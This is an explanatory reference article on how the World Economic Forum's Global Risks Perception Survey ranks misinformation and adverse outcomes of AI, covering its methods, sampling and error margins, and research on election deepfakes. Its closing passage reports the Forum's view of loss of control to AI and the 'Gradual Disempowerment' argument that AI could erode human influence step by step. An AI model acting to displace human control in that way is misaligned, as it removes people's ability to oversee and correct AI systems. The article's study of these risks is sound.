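# The World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey and its rankings of AI risk

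## How the survey works and how a ranking is made

The World Economic Forum is a foundation near Geneva, best known for its meeting of political and business leaders each January in Davos, Switzerland. Shortly before that meeting it publishes the Global Risks Report, which first appeared in 2006 and reached its 21st edition in January 2026. The report's rankings come from a questionnaire, the Global Risks Perception Survey (the Perception Survey). The Forum gives it to people in its own networks: executives, academics, officials, staff of international organisations and members of civil society groups. Respondents rate a fixed list of risks, and the Forum ranks the risks by average rating.

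Two items on that list, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" and "misinformation and disinformation", relate to AI. People often cite their rankings as evidence of how seriously the world's elites take AI. The strength of that evidence depends on how the Forum produces the rankings.

Work on the project began in 2004. Erwann Michel-Kerjan of the Wharton School, who took part from the start and later served on the project's advisory board, described its aims in Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* (2017). The founders wanted to cover 30 to 40 risks at once, when most risk reports covered one or two, look ten years ahead, and map how risks trigger each other. Michel-Kerjan cautioned scientists that nobody could precisely "measure" so many risks, and that the project gathers perceptions each year.

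Insurance companies were partners in the work for most of its history. The cover of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* (2009) lists the bank Citigroup, the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, the reinsurer Swiss Re, the Wharton School's risk centre and the insurer Zurich. Marsh McLennan and Zurich were still partners on the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), together with the Korean SK Group. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) instead describes the Forum as its sole producer and thanks Marsh and Zurich as longstanding partners on earlier editions.

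### From likelihood and impact to severity alone

Early editions charted risks much as an insurer would. In 2009 the World Economic Forum placed 36 risks in bands of likelihood over ten years, from below 1% to above 20%, and in bands of economic loss, from $2–10 billion up to more than $1 trillion. A second chart used deaths instead of economic loss. The assessors applied actuarial principles where enough data existed and relied on expert opinion elsewhere. Only a little over 120 experts and members of the Forum's advisory councils completed that year's Perception Survey, and the Forum used their answers only to draw the links between risks.

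For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2012 Seventh Edition* (2012), the Forum asked 469 experts and industry leaders to rate the impact of 50 risks on a five-point scale. The scale replaced measures in dollars and lives lost because the Forum thought it more intuitive. Respondents still judged likelihood too, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Socio-economic global risks eclipse environmental risks in 2012* (2012).

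Likelihood stayed in the survey for most of the following decade, though the scales changed. Respondents scored it separately from impact, so a reader could tell a likely but minor risk from an unlikely but severe one. For the 2017 report, according to a note that Zurich reproduced, they scored likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5. By the 2020 report, the World Economic Forum used a scale of 1 to 5 for both. According to the policy institute IISD, respondents to the 2021 survey rated how likely each risk was over the next decade and how severe its impact would be if it occurred.

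The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) dropped the likelihood rating. Respondents picked nine of 37 risks and ranked them by the damage each could do within ten years. A first place earned nine points, a second place eight, and so on. The Forum said it used ranking instead of rating because people could answer with more confidence. It kept a question, already used in 2021, about when each risk would become a critical threat, but the answers give only the expected timing of a risk, not its probability.

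The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) introduced the present survey design. Each respondent scores the severity of every listed risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum takes a simple average. The 2023 report also added misinformation and disinformation to the list. The 2025 and 2026 reports use the same procedure, so severity ranks can be compared no further back than 2023. The 2020 and 2026 reports, for example, based their "top global risks" on different questions.

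### What the 2025–2026 survey asks

The Forum collected the answers for the 2026 report between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Each January's report usually draws on opinions from the previous late summer or autumn.

The Forum defines a global risk as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". This is stricter than the definition in the 2022 report, which required only significant harm to several countries or industries. The Forum gives respondents a list of 33 risks: nine economic, eight societal, six environmental, six technological and four geopolitical. Respondents may nominate a risk they think is missing, but the ranking includes only the 33 on the list.

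Both AI-related items are in the technological group. The World Economic Forum defines adverse outcomes of AI technologies as "Intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities" for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, and it includes generative AI. A biased hiring tool and a loss of human control over AI systems both fit this definition, so a single score covers both.

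The Forum defines misinformation and disinformation as "Persistent false information (deliberate or otherwise) widely spread through media networks" that significantly shifts public opinion towards distrust in facts and authority. Its examples are false, imposter, manipulated and fabricated content. The definition does not mention AI, so someone worried about partisan television and someone worried about AI-generated video rate the same item, and the average does not distinguish between their concerns.

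Some harms from AI fall at least partly under other items. The definition of "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment" includes displacement due to automation. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), the concentration of technological power, previously a separate technological risk, became part of an economic item, "concentration of strategic resources and technologies". Someone who fears mass job losses from AI could therefore give a high score to unemployment, the AI item, or both.

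The questionnaire opens with the current-risk question. Respondents choose the one risk of the 33 that they think is "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026", and the Forum counts the votes. This is the only remaining question in which respondents explicitly judge relative likelihood. Results from reports before 2025 are not directly comparable with later ones, because respondents chose up to five risks from a separate list of 20 for the 2024 report and ranked five out of 14 for the 2023 report. In its overview of the method, the World Economic Forum refers to severity over one, two and ten years, but for the one-year horizon respondents cast only this single vote and do not rate severity.

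The share of votes falls quickly down that list. In the 2026 report, geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals) received 18% and state-based armed conflict received 14%, but 23 of the 33 risks received 2% or less. Twelve of those 23 have a rounded share of 1%, or between 7 and 19 votes each from 1,302 respondents, so their order depends on the choices of a few people.

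Respondents next rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten years, 66 ratings in all. The Forum tells them to consider effects on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. It then takes a simple average of the ratings for each risk and period, called the severity score, and ranks the risks from highest to lowest for each period. The score measures severity, not probability. The later section on criticism discusses whether severity alone is the right basis for a ranking.

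A risk's rank among the 33 also depends on how respondents score the other 32. A risk can climb while its own score falls if the scores of the risks just above it fall further. Changes to the list can also move other risks up or down a place, even if no respondent has changed their mind. For the 2025 report, the Forum added online harms, split inequality from lack of economic opportunity, and merged terrorism into state-based armed conflict. The only change for 2026 was that "cyber espionage and warfare" became "cyber insecurity".

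In the third part, on consequences, each respondent sees ten risks drawn at random from the list and picks up to five others that each one is likely to trigger. The Forum draws a network from these answers. The size of a risk's node reflects all the links respondents drew to or from it, and the thickness of a line reflects how often they named one risk as a consequence of another. The network leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents identified. Inequality had the most connections in both the 2025 and 2026 reports.

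In the next question, on governance, respondents choose which approaches have the most potential to reduce or prepare for the risks they scored 6 or 7 over ten years. The nine options include national and local regulation, global treaties, research and development, corporate strategies and public awareness. The answers about AI therefore come only from people who already consider that risk very severe.

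The survey ends with questions about the general outlook. Respondents choose among four descriptions of the political order in ten years' time, then describe the world over the next two and ten years as calm, stable, unsettled, turbulent or stormy. In the 2025–2026 survey, they also did this for each of the five risk categories for the first time.

### Who answers, and whose answers count

The sample is not random. In its 2022 report, the World Economic Forum said it had sought respondents from its own communities, including the Global Shapers, its network for younger people; from the professional contacts of the report's advisory board; and from the members of the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. The Forum also thanks the institute and the head of the institute's Indian affiliate for their support with the 2025–2026 survey. In its appendix, the Forum gives the number of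 responses but not the number of invitations, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate.

The Forum received 1,564 responses for the 2026 report and kept 1,302. It counted a response only if the person spent at least two minutes on the form and answered at least one question that was not about their own background. In the 2023 report, one such answer was enough. The Forum also used browser cookies to filter out multiple submissions, and it removed partial responses whose IP number and background answers overlapped with those of a complete one. These rules screen out duplicates and the most careless responses, though two minutes is little time for a form with 66 severity ratings.

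All 1,302 respondents answered the current-risk question, but not all of them finished the survey. Of these, 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk over at least one horizon, 934 answered the consequences question, and 738 answered the governance question. The headline figure of "over 1,300 experts" therefore applies to the current-risk question, while the two-year and ten-year rankings are based on at most 1,105 people, and possibly fewer for any single item.

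Business supplied 38% of the respondents, academia 24%, civil society 13%, and government and international organisations about 10% each. The remaining 5% were classed as "other". More than half of respondents lived in Europe (37.3%) or Northern America (19.1%). Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, accounted for 6.1%, and Sub-Saharan Africa for 5.6%. Men made up 59.9% of respondents. People in their fifties were the largest age group at 30%, and 11% of respondents were under 30.

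The World Economic Forum weights all respondents equally in the global rankings, without adjusting for a region's population or a stakeholder group's size. The 495 respondents from business together therefore have about four times as much influence on the rankings as the 124 from government. The Forum also publishes separate top-ten lists by stakeholder group and by age, and it runs a second survey of business leaders about risks to their own countries.

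The sample also changes from year to year. The Forum kept 909 responses for the 2025 report and 1,302 for the 2026 report, so at least 393 of the people counted in the 2026 rankings were not counted in the 2025 rankings. A risk can move in the rankings because opinions changed or because different people answered.

### How much one place is worth

The AI item's two-year score shows how a rank comes about. In the 2026 report the shares of respondents choosing each score from 1 to 7 were 6%, 22%, 26%, 21%, 15%, 5% and 4%. They add up to 99% because of rounding. Multiplying each score by its share gives

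(1 × 6) + (2 × 22) + (3 × 26) + (4 × 21) + (5 × 15) + (6 × 5) + (7 × 4) = 345,

and 345 divided by 99 is about 3.5, in line with the 3.50 that the World Economic Forum prints. That average put the item 30th out of 33. It conceals a good deal of disagreement: more than half of the respondents gave a 3 or lower, while 9% gave a 6 or a 7.

The Forum publishes no margins of error, so it is unclear how finely its ranks can be read. This reference calculated the average gap between places from the Forum's printed figures. In the ten-year ranking, the AI item came 5th with an average of 5.28 and geoeconomic confrontation came 19th with 4.57. That is a difference of 0.71 points over 14 places, or about 0.05 points per place. In the two-year ranking, geoeconomic confrontation came first, and the shares printed for it imply an average of roughly 5.0. The AI item came 30th with 3.50, so the gap is again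 about 0.05 points per place.

The margin of error on a single average is larger than that, and depends on how widely the ratings scatter and how many people gave them. The ten-year ratings of the AI item have a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of about 1.6. Dividing by the square root of 1,105 gives 0.048, and multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives 0.094. So even if the Forum had drawn its respondents at random from a well-defined population of experts, each average would be uncertain by nearly 0.1 points, or about two places in the ranking, either way. Because the sample is not random, the true uncertainty is probably greater, but it can't be calculated with a formula.

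Within one survey, the same people rate both of the risks in a comparison. Somebody who scores everything high raises both averages, so part of the error cancels out when the two are compared. How much cancels depends on how strongly the two sets of ratings are correlated, which the Forum does not disclose. The step of 0.05 between neighbouring risks is also an average, and the spacing is uneven, so some neighbours may be well apart and others practically tied.

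Comparisons between years are less reliable because they combine the errors of two surveys. At most 780 people rated severity for the 2025 report. If their ratings varied about as much as those for the 2026 report, and if the two samples are treated as separate, an item's average would have to change by about 0.15 points between the two reports to stand out from chance. That is around three places in the ranking, so a rise or fall of one place from one year to the next could easily be due to chance.

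## Misinformation as the top short-term risk

The World Economic Forum first listed misinformation and disinformation in its 2023 report, ranking it 16th of 32 risks over two years and 11th over ten. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) ranked it first over two years and fifth over ten. It has stayed near the top since.

| Report | Current-risk question | Two-year ranking | Ten-year ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
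| 2023 | outside the top five | 16th of 32 | 11th of 32 |
| 2024 | 2nd of 20, worded as "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" (53%, up to five choices each) | 1st of 34 | 5th of 34 |
| 2025 | 4th of 33 | 1st of 33 | 5th of 33 |
| 2026 | 5th of 33 (7%, one choice each) | 2nd of 33 | 4th of 33 |

Part of the 15-place jump in 2024 came from changes to the list. The Forum had removed three risks that ranked above misinformation in 2023: failure to mitigate climate change, failure to adapt to it, and ineffective multilateral institutions. It had also dropped the separate entry for the cost-of-living crisis, which ranked first in 2023. Those four changes would have lifted misinformation to 12th. It rose the other 11 places because respondents rated it as more severe relative to other risks, in a year when severity scores fell overall.

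The timing fits the spread of generative AI. The Forum collected the answers for the 2023 report shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and those for the 2024 report between 4 September and 9 October 2023. But many elections were also approaching when the second group responded, and the severity scores don't show how much of their concern came from AI and how much from the elections.

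Misinformation's lead over interstate armed conflict in the 2024 report was too large to be chance. Misinformation averaged 4.7 on the seven-point scale, while conflict, in fifth place, averaged 4.2. About 16% of respondents gave misinformation the maximum score of 7, twice the share that gave it to conflict. Businesspeople, academics, officials, staff of international organisations and civil society members all ranked misinformation first or second, so the result did not come from one part of the sample.

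Misinformation stayed first in the two-year ranking and fifth in the ten-year ranking in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025). In the 2026 report, it fell to second in the two-year ranking because geoeconomic confrontation climbed eight places to overtake it, though younger respondents still rated misinformation higher, according to the World Economic Forum. Its rise from fifth to fourth in the ten-year ranking is small enough to be chance.

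Business leaders' views were more mixed when the Forum asked about their own countries. In a separate questionnaire, the Executive Opinion Survey, the Forum asks over 11,000 business leaders to pick the five biggest threats to their country over the next two years from a list of 36. In 2023, misinformation ranked first in India, 6th in the United States, 11th in both the United Kingdom and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. All of these countries had elections coming up. The World Economic Forum reported that by the 2025 survey, misinformation ranked second in Northern America and was in the top ten in 67 of 116 countries.

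### How far the "AI" label is accurate

The item that respondents ranked first in 2024 covers false information of any origin. Headlines such as AP News' *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says* (2024) overstated AI's part in what they were rating.

However, the Forum encouraged people to read the ranking as being about AI. Its website summary, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), put the ranking next to a statement that AI "is amplifying manipulated and distorted information". A reader could easily mistake the Forum's explanation of the survey result for part of the result itself.

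Respondents did judge AI-generated falsehoods in a separate question in the 2024 report, which covered current risks and had its own list of 20. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second with 53%, behind extreme weather with 66% and ahead of polarization with 46%.

Even that figure may overstate the concern about AI. The list had no entry for misinformation from other sources, so a respondent who worried about politicians lying had to choose the AI version, write in another risk or leave the subject out. The question was also about which crises were likely within a year, while the two-year ranking is about severity. The claim that "AI-powered misinformation is the biggest short-term threat" combines the subject of one question with the ranking from the other.

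### The Forum's case in 2024

AI was central to the Forum's explanation of why the risk was growing. Easy-to-use AI tools let people without special skills clone a voice or counterfeit a website. Readers and detection software were finding AI-made content harder to recognise, and research on detection received far less money than the technology itself. Campaigns could tailor falsehoods to particular groups and send them through services such as WhatsApp, where outsiders struggle to trace them. The Forum doubted that labels would be enough, because a fabricated campaign video can still anger voters when it carries a warning.

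This came when nearly three billion people were due to vote within two years, in countries including Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the Forum, pointed to how quickly fakes can be produced, the lack of watermarks in many countries and the public's limited training in spotting fakes. She called this "a very potent mix", according to Insurance Business' *Global risks "stretching the world's adaptive capacity to its limit," WEF warns*.

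The Forum worried more about whether people would accept new governments as legitimate than about any particular election result. It argued that if enough voters believed an election had been corrupted, protests could turn into violence and, in extreme cases, state collapse. Of all the links between risks that survey respondents identified, the strongest was between misinformation and societal polarization. The Forum reasoned that people in divided societies more readily believe claims that suit their side. A campaign may also mislead voters without faking anything, by casting doubt on a genuine recording.

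Lastly, the Forum argued that some governments might act too slowly for fear of restricting free speech, while others might use the fight against falsehood as an excuse to decide what is true and silence opponents. It noted that people had already gone to prison for online speech in Belarus and Nicaragua, and that others had been killed for it in Myanmar and Iran. It thought democracies were at risk too, and mentioned that Twitter and YouTube had agreed in January 2023 to remove links to a BBC documentary in India.

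The examples of repression had already happened, but the claims about AI and elections were mostly forecasts, phrased with "could" and "may". For them to come true, fakes would have to reach voters, voters would have to believe them, and the belief would have to change how people voted or whether they accepted the result. Much of the later dispute is about these steps.

### The comparison with wars

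Critics ridiculed the ranking within a day. Blaze Media's *World Economic Forum ranks weather and 'misinformation' as greatest global risks* (2024) contrasted it with nearly 500,000 Russian troops in Ukraine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and threats from North Korea and China. The law professor Jonathan Turley called the finding "absurd" and saw it as a pretext for speech controls (Turley (2024), in *World Economic Forum Declares “Disinformation” to be the World’s Greatest Threat*). In a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Experts Declare Misinformation Greatest Threat in the World* (2024), the statistician Nate Silver wrote that misinformation "is not really a coherent concept" and compared citing it to blaming "the vapours" for an illness instead of looking for root causes.

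Turley's charge is hard to reconcile with the report, because the Forum warned at length about censorship in it. The comparison with wars is stronger, but two features of the survey weaken it. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, two days before the survey closed, so few respondents can have had the Gaza war in mind. The 2024 list also split violence into several items, including interstate conflict (5th), intrastate violence (17th), weapons of mass destruction and related hazards (31st) and terrorism (32nd), but counted all false information as one.

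These points don't fully answer the critics. Respondents scored misinformation above armed conflict even though Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was well into its second year. The next survey came after a year of fighting in Gaza. According to the World Economic Forum, 23% of respondents chose state-based armed conflict as the most likely crisis of 2025, but misinformation again ranked first for severity over two years, and conflict ranked third.

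Silver's complaint points to a problem in the item's wording. The definition covers only false information that shifts public opinion "in a significant way" towards distrust, so respondents are rating the severity of misinformation that has already worked. A respondent could give it a 7 and also believe, without contradiction, that most misinformation has no effect. Research is needed to determine whether it does, and some researchers had challenged the fears about AI before the ranking came out.

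### Whether AI fakes sway elections

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that three fears about generative AI are overblown: that it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing, and able to target individuals.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already free and abundant online, yet the average user saw very little of them. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumed most of them. Adding more would have little effect unless people wanted more than they could already find.

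On quality, they pointed out that photo-editing software had allowed convincing fakes for decades, but propagandists often didn't use it because a real picture with a false caption worked well enough. AI can also help reliable outlets. Since people see much more reliable news than false news, AI would have to increase the appeal of false stories 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable ones for the net effect to favour false news. On targeting, they noted that personalised messages are cheap to write, but getting them to the right people still costs money, and studies of targeted political advertising had found small effects at best.

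Their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they accepted that AI might do more harm elsewhere. This limit matters because the Forum's list of elections included Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, tested fears about AI misinformation in the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper opens with the Forum's ranking as an example of those fears. They examined all 78 uses of AI in that year's elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide, recording the purpose of each and estimating what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce by other means. They concluded that reducing the demand for misinformation matters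 more than restricting the technology.

Because their count relies on a database of known cases, it leaves out fakes that nobody detected, and those that circulated only in private chats are especially likely to be missing. It also doesn't measure how many voters saw the fakes or changed their minds because of them.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay looked back at 2024 and concluded that the predicted effects of AI had not happened and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, had mattered far more. They relied heavily on research into political advertising. An analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months,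 with minimal effect. Simon and Altay argued that if professional campaigns with large budgets persuade so few people, an isolated deepfake is unlikely to persuade more.

This is good evidence against large direct effects on votes. It is weaker evidence against the Forum's main fear, that losers would refuse to accept results. An average near zero can also hide effects that matter in a close race, and the experiment with 1.7 million voters did find small differences in turnout.

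Simon and Altay also acknowledged that conversations with AI chatbots can change people's opinions, for example by weakening belief in conspiracy theories. They expected the effect on elections to stay small for now because getting voters into such conversations is expensive and only 7% of people in one survey used generative AI for political news. Low use is becoming less of a barrier, as the use of AI tools for finding information rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in figures that the World Economic Forum cited in its 2026 report.

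### The case that the danger is real

Defenders of the ranking have mostly pointed to harm that misinformation has already done without AI. At the end of January 2024, the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden and the philosopher Andy Norman answered Silver and other critics in Scientific American's *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*. Their main example was COVID-19. Before the pandemic, registered Republicans and Democrats in the United States died at equal rates. After vaccines became widely available, excess death rates were up to 43% higher among Republicans, whose politicians and television networks had often attacked the vaccines. The gap was widest in counties with the lowest vaccination rates and almost vanished in those with the highest.

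The pattern fits their explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from false claims and how much from existing distrust. The three authors are quick to conclude that people who hold false beliefs were lied to. Simon, Altay and Mercier would reply that distrustful people go looking for false claims.

The *Scientific American* article answered the complaint that misinformation is a subjective label by arguing that it often has recognisable marks, such as incoherence, cherry-picking and scapegoating. Lewandowsky, Ullrich Ecker and five colleagues developed this argument in a 2024 journal article, which said that deliberate disinformation is "demonstrably harmful" to public health and policymaking, according to a summary by Iyer (2024), *Researchers Validate the Dangers of Disinformation*. They cited the tobacco industry's 50-year campaign about the health risks of smoking, which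 US federal courts recognised as deliberate deception. This answers Silver's complaint for clear cases of lying, but the survey item also covers honest mistakes, and respondents decide for themselves what counts.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Simon and Altay think lying politicians are a bigger problem than AI, and the Forum's item includes lying politicians. Lewandowsky and his co-authors based their case on television networks and party leaders, and it includes no deepfakes. The evidence gives some support to a high rank for misinformation in general, but much less to one for the "AI-powered" misinformation in the headlines. The camps still disagree about how much false claims change people's beliefs, which affects whether misinformation deserved first place.

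### Elections in 2025 and 2026

In its 2026 report, the World Economic Forum described deepfakes as still "relatively new" in the 2024 elections and wrote that they had since started to proliferate and to influence politics more. It listed fabricated content in recent elections in the United States, Ireland, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Japan, India and Argentina. It also cited a survey in which 58% of people worldwide were concerned about telling truth from falsehood in online news, and research in which 87% of people in the United Kingdom worried about deepfakes affecting election results. The examples are evidence that fakes are widespread and the surveys that people fear them, but neither measures an effect on votes. The fear could itself do harm if it leads people to distrust genuine news.

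Many political users of AI have so far had reasons to be open about it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote their own side, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. This matches the large share of non-deceptive uses that Kapoor and Narayanan counted, but it suggests a less reassuring explanation. Better AI would change little if propagandists held back because cheap fakes already met their needs, but if they hold back because they fear lawsuits and scandal, that restraint could disappear wherever those risks are low.

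Most US state laws on deepfakes in election campaigns require political actors only to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), published in April ahead of the midterm elections. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the magazine that legislation was a noble effort, but that the technology was moving so fast that lawmakers would be "addressing yesterday's problems".

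## Adverse outcomes of AI: low over two years, high over ten

Respondents have rated the survey's other AI-related item, adverse outcomes of AI technologies, in three reports. Each time they ranked it among the six lowest risks for the next two years and among the six highest for the next ten.

### AI before it had its own item

The Forum wrote about AI for years before asking anyone to rate it as a separate risk. The 2015 report included emerging technology among its "risks in focus" and discussed ethical dilemmas in AI and biotechnology, according to the Forum's *Understanding the Technology Risks Landscape* (2017).

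For the 2017 report, the Forum added a module on 12 emerging technologies to the Perception Survey. Respondents expected AI and robotics to bring both the greatest benefits and the greatest harm of the 12, and thought this field most needed better governance, according to the World Economic Forum's *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017). Biotechnology was the other field they singled out. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) noted that biotechnology already had plenty of regulation, though slow-moving, while AI had little.

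The 2017 report also had a chapter called "Assessing the Risk of Artificial Intelligence". It covered the dangers of letting AI programs take over decisions from people, and the debate about whether and how to prepare for machines with greater general intelligence than humans.

However, the module compared AI only with other technologies. In the main ranking of global risks, AI was still part of a broader item. The World Economic Forum (2018) listed "adverse consequences of technological advances", so people worried about AI and people worried about gene editing rated the same item. In the 2023 report, the broad item was "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which still included AI.

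AI first had its own item in the 2024 report, for which the Forum surveyed people less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. "Frontier technologies" stayed on the list to cover fields such as quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. In the 2026 report, frontier technologies ranked last over two years and 25th over ten, 20 places below AI. Respondents' long-term concern is therefore about AI in particular rather than new technology in general.

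### The ranks since 2024

| Report | Current-risk question | Two-year ranking | Ten-year ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | not comparable (separate list of 20) | 29th of 34 | 6th of 34 |
| 2025 | 13th of 33 | 31st of 33 | 6th of 33 |
| 2026 | 8th of 33 (4%) | 30th of 33 (score 3.50) | 5th of 33 (score 5.28) |

The severity ranks have barely changed. AI rose from sixth to fifth in the ten-year ranking because natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth, which moved misinformation and AI up a place each. Changes this small could easily be due to chance (see the first section).

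The current-risk question shows a clearer change. In the 2025 report, AI ranked below inequality, which was tenth with 2% of the votes, so AI had at most about 2%. A year later it had 4%, or roughly 50 of the 1,302 respondents. The margin of error on that share is about one percentage point, so the increase is probably real, though rounding and the change of respondents make its size uncertain.

AI ranked 8th as the most likely crisis of 2026 but 30th for severity over two years, partly because the first question is about likelihood and the second about severity. The Forum also counts the answers differently. Most risks get very few votes in the question about 2026, so a small group of worried people can lift AI into the top ten. In the severity ranking, the Forum averages the same people's high scores with everyone else's low ones.

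### The "climb" from 30th to 5th

In its press release for the 2026 report, the World Economic Forum wrote that "AI anxiety soars" and that AI showed "the starkest trajectory" of any risk, "climbing" from 30th place in the two-year ranking to 5th in the ten-year ranking.

Some journalists took this for a change over time. In the CNBC story *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business*, Brewer and Handley wrote that no other issue in the survey had "soared higher and faster". They described AI as moving "from 30th place among short-term risks as of last year" to fifth among long-term risks in the latest rankings.

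Both ranks come from the same survey, taken in August and September 2025, so the "climb" is the difference between the same people's answers about the next two years and the next ten. AI's two-year rank was 31st in the previous year's report and 30th in this one.

The press release made it easy to misread "soars" as a change from the year before. Its line about AI anxiety also reported that environmental risks had "declined in ranking in the short term", which is a comparison with the previous year, and the line above it gave changes "year-on-year".

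The gap between the two-year and ten-year rankings was already 23 places in the 2024 report and 25 in the 2025 report, the same as in 2026. The gap is therefore not evidence that anxiety about AI rose between the 2025 and 2026 reports. The only published evidence of a rise is the current-risk vote, which the press release did not mention in connection with AI.

Respondents expect almost every risk to become more severe over ten years. Geoeconomic confrontation was the only exception in the 2026 report, according to the World Economic Forum. AI had the largest rise in rank between the two-year and ten-year horizons, at 25 places, but biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse climbed 24, from 26th to 2nd. AI's severity score rose by 1.78 points, less than the score for biodiversity loss.

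Over the two-year period, 4% of respondents gave AI the maximum score of 7, while 28% did over the ten-year period. About half gave it a 6 or a 7 over the ten-year period.

### Why the two-year rank is low

The World Economic Forum suggests that the risk ranked 30th either because respondents see harm from AI as "still relatively distant" or because they count it under more immediate risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

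The much higher ten-year scores make sense if respondents see adverse outcomes of AI as distant. Answers to another question also fit this explanation. For technological risks, 32% of respondents expected a calm or stable outlook over the next two years, a relatively positive result compared with the other categories. Only 18% expected one over the next ten years.

There is also some evidence that respondents count near-term AI harm under other risks. The risks most closely associated with AI in the 2026 survey included misinformation and cyber insecurity, which ranked second and sixth over two years. A respondent who expects AI to produce many fakes and cyberattacks by 2028 could express that fear fully through those two items and score the AI item low.

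But this cannot easily explain the gap between the horizons on its own. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are on the list for both periods, so respondents could also count AI's harms under them over ten years. The explanation works better if the harms people expect soon mostly have their own items, while those they expect later, such as a loss of human control, have no obvious place except under AI. In that case both explanations would be partly right. The survey can't show whether this is so, because the Forum does not ask respondents which harms they have in mind when they rate AI.

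In its 2025 report, the World Economic Forum warned against complacency about AI's low two-year ranking, given how quickly the technology was changing and spreading. This suggests that the Forum did not entirely trust its respondents' short-term judgement.

### What the Forum means by harm from AI

The definition of the AI item is very broad, so the reports' chapters on AI are the best guide to what worries the Forum itself. The 2024 report has a chapter called "AI in charge", and the 2026 report has one called "AI at large". The 2025 report has no chapter on AI and discusses it mainly in connection with polarization and biotechnology.

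The Forum's staff write these chapters with help from outside experts, so the chapters don't necessarily describe what respondents were thinking. The closest description is a list in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2034* (2024), the second chapter of the 2024 report. Besides the possibility of artificial general intelligence, the main concerns respondents raised were misinformation, job losses, crime and cyberattacks, discrimination, the use of AI in critical decisions, and weapons. The Forum did not publish how many people raised each one.

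**Concentrated markets.** The 2024 chapter is largely about who owns AI. The Forum argued that a few companies and countries control the supply chain, and that high costs, scarce talent and private data would keep it that way. If banks and governments rely on the same few models or a single cloud provider, one weakness could affect all of them. Rules might not reduce this concentration, since licensing could give regulators more oversight but also protect the companies that already have licences. Poorer countries could get few of the benefits and have less protection from misuse.

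By 2026 the Forum's emphasis had moved to jobs. In the worst case it describes, productivity and unemployment rise together. Highly skilled workers and owners of capital take most of the gains, the middle class loses income and spends less, and the economy shrinks just as governments lose tax revenue and face high debt payments. The Forum calls the result a permanently "K-shaped" economy, in which some groups keep gaining while others keep losing.

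The job forecasts behind this vary widely. In 2024 the World Economic Forum cited an estimate of 69 million jobs created and 83 million lost over five years, a net loss of 14 million. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of 170 million created and 92 million displaced by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. But it also cites a warning that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Because these estimates differ so much, the chapter is better read as a description of what could go wrong than as a prediction.

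**Loss of purpose.** The Forum also asks what people would do if AI took over much of their work. A universal basic income could replace lost wages, but perhaps not the identity and sense of contribution that many people get from a job. The Forum cites research that links unemployment to depression and anxiety, even in countries with welfare states, and finds that these problems ease when people return to work. That research is about people who lost their jobs in societies where most people worked, so it may not apply to a society in which few people need to work.

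The 2024 and 2026 chapters both describe wars that start by mistake. In the 2024 example, an AI system mistakes fighter jets flying close to a rival's airspace for an attack. In the 2026 example, an automated warning system misinterprets a missile test, the other side's AI responds, and a crisis that would once have taken days escalates in seconds. The 2026 chapter adds that keeping people in charge does not remove the danger, because they may trust the system too much under pressure or act on fabricated orders and battlefield footage. Both chapters also mention that small groups could use AI to develop biological weapons.

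The World Economic Forum calls a loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat to societies". It argues that ordinary, incremental progress could slowly move power from people to AI as agents and robots take over more tasks. It does not describe a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine.

For this the Forum cites *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, voters and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to respond to people. Humanity could lose its influence through steps that can each look sensible at the time, even if no AI system rebels.

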